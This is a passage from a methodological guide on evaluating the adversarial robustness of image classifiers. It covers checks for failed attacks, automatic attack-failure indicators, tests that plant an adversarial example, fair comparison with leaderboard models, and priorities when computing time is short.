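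Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to quote the lowest known score of an earlier defence. If a paper reported 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the comparison should use 80%. Releasing code and weights makes such corrections much easier. Some members of this team had re-tested a group of defences from a 2018 conference, and they spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as evaluating their security.

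### How to tell whether an attack has failed

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can reveal a broken attack, several of which need only a few images.

| Check | Expected result | Likely fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many steps with one step | many steps fool more images | badly chosen step size or a bug |
| Increase ε | accuracy falls | flawed attack or masked gradient |
| Remove the limit on ε | accuracy reaches 0% | the attack is applied incorrectly |
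| Double the number of steps | accuracy hardly changes | the attack had not converged |
| Run a gradient-free attack | it fools almost no image that the gradient-based attack missed | masked gradient |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | they find nothing that the attack missed | poor search |
| Attack a similar undefended model | the attack succeeds | faulty code, or a part of the model that blocks the attack by accident |

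In the invented case, doubling the team's attack steps from 20 to 40 lowers their network's score from 75% to 73%. This check takes minutes and would have shown the team that 75% was too high.

Carlini and colleagues call their list of checks "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it blindly. A useless defence can pass every check, and some of the strongest defences known in 2019 had not gone through all of them.

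Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of advice into six automatic measurements, each of which points to a fault and a remedy.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or its computation fails | replace the faulty component with a smooth substitute when computing gradients |
| Unstable predictions | the loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points within 0.001 of the image | average the loss over many random changes |
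| Silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless image | keep the best image found |
| Incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | the image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | attack the whole model |
| Unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on ε | change the loss |

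The tester checks the first two indicators before the main attack, because a useless gradient would waste the whole run. These checks need only about ten images. After the attack, the tester checks for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fixes any problems and repeats the attack on the affected images. Finally, the tester runs the attack without a limit, again on about ten images.

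Silent success is easy to overlook. Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries at the time (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks). A tester who uses such code will overestimate robust accuracy even if the search itself works perfectly.

The indicators were tested on evaluations already known to be wrong, with 100 images each. One evaluation was of an ensemble of networks that its designers had tested with ten PGD steps. The incomplete-optimisation indicator triggered on every image, and increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. The k-winners-take-all network triggered four of the six indicators, and fixing the attack lowered robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still triggered afterwards, which was a correct sign that a stronger attack might exist. No indicator triggered for an ordinary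 network with 0% robust accuracy or for an adversarially trained one with 48%.

The unconstrained-attack indicator seems to give false alarms on adversarially trained networks. It triggered for all six additional robust models that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they called those evaluations unreliable. Five of the models were on RobustBench, where stronger attacks have rarely lowered the scores of plain adversarially trained networks by more than about a tenth of a point. An attack that gets stuck far from the original image can still search effectively within 8/255 of it. The alarm is more convincing for the sixth model, which kept 90% accuracy at 8/255 and on which the unconstrained attack failed for all ten images.

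### Planting an adversarial example

The indicators look for symptoms of known faults. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack directly by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. For each test image, they do the following:

1. Create many slightly changed copies well inside the permitted region and one or more copies exactly at distance ε.
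2. Pass all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features.
3. Train a new two-class final layer that separates the inner copies from those at distance ε without a single mistake. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Attack the resulting classifier, starting from the original image, with the same attack and the same ε as in the main evaluation.

Every copy at distance ε is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a good attack should succeed on almost every image. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%. They also try random changes, about as many as the attack makes queries. If random changes succeed nearly as often as the attack, passing the test is little evidence that the attack is good.

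They applied the test to the evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 failed. In one of the failed evaluations, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a bug let some layers keep updating their internal statistics, which changed the network while PGD was running. After the researchers froze these layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example 100% of the time and passed the test. The defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

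The two flawed evaluations that passed show the limits of the test. In one, the researchers had set the attack to move images away from the *predicted* label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this, because its two-class classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

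A failed test shows that the attack is weak on this kind of model, but it doesn't give the true robust accuracy. Four of the stronger attacks that later broke these defences also failed the test. AutoAttack users have to adapt the test, because AutoAttack's DLR losses don't work with only two classes.

### Does masking treat a general model fairly?

The leaderboard model learned to separate 1,000 classes, while the team's network learned to separate only ten. Masking removes the extra classes from the leaderboard model's output but doesn't change its features or weights. The model may use some of its capacity to tell dog breeds apart, whereas a network trained only on the ten classes could use that capacity for those classes. Its masked score may therefore be lower than the score it could reach after some adaptation.

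The team should therefore also freeze the general model's features, train a new ten-class final layer on their own training images, and report scores for both this version and the masked one. The best possible new layer is at least as robust as masking, but training may produce a worse one. Starting from the old weights and training on adversarial examples reduces that risk. If the team keeps only the better version, they should choose it using images outside the test set.

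In the invented case, the leaderboard model is already 16 points ahead with masking, so a better final layer could only increase its lead. Retraining that layer matters more when the team's network is ahead. If the network led the masked leaderboard model by three points but trailed the retrained version by two, the team could claim that it beats the leaderboard model as published, but not that it learned more robust features.

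### What to keep when computing time is short

Not every team has the computing time for the whole procedure, but publishing the classes, image identifiers, units and training data takes almost none, so there is no reason to leave these out.

The next control to keep is one masked reference model on the same images, even if the attack is weak. In the invented example, 20-step PGD on 500 images takes 10,000 gradient steps and turns the 15-point lead into a 13-point deficit. Running AutoAttack on the masked model takes at least 80 times as many gradient steps, plus more than two million queries, and changes the difference by only another three points. A stronger attack could have a much larger effect on other models, as it did on some of the 42 encoders tested at 10 and 200 steps.

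A stronger attack should therefore come next, after the quick checks on ten images. Running the full AutoAttack suite is practical on a small network. Croce and colleagues needed 1.6 hours on one graphics card to run it on a ResNet-18 with 5,000 ImageNet images. A similar network would take perhaps half an hour on 500 images, of which a far larger share survive. For a slow model, the targeted Auto-PGD attack alone is a reasonable substitute, as long as it isn't reported as AutoAttack.

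If a model has an unusual component, an adaptive attack is more important than a second reference model. For plain networks, adding reference models is the first priority, followed by the curves and the retrained final layer. Repeated training runs are a lower priority unless the paper includes a claim about a training method.

### When no reference model can be run

Sometimes the published model's weights aren't available, or the custom dataset contains classes that no public model recognises, such as types of cells under a microscope, which makes masking impossible. A public model with a new final layer still provides a partial link to the published results, but its score depends on both the features and the new layer, so the published score no longer applies.

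If a model's training recipe is published and only its weights are missing, the team can use the recipe to train a baseline on their own images. They can then compare their method with the published one, though not with the original trained model. This lets them claim that one network is more robust than another on this dataset, under this attack and at this perturbation size. Such a claim can be valuable without a leaderboard. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* compares defences that make it harder to reconstruct training photographs from a face-recognition network. Each percentage-point drop in leakage was associated with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of robust accuracy, depending on the perturbation size. Finding this only required testing the networks in the study in the same way.

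The team can't claim a place on the leaderboard or even say whether their network would score higher than the published model on their own dataset. In the invented case, the published 60% was 26 percentage points below what the same model achieved on the ten-class task. Without a reference model, they could write that their network correctly classifies 70% of their 500 images under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with, say, 61% for a ResNet-50 trained on the same images with standard adversarial training. They should leave the leaderboard's 60% out of that table, because readers will compare the numbers regardless of the caption.
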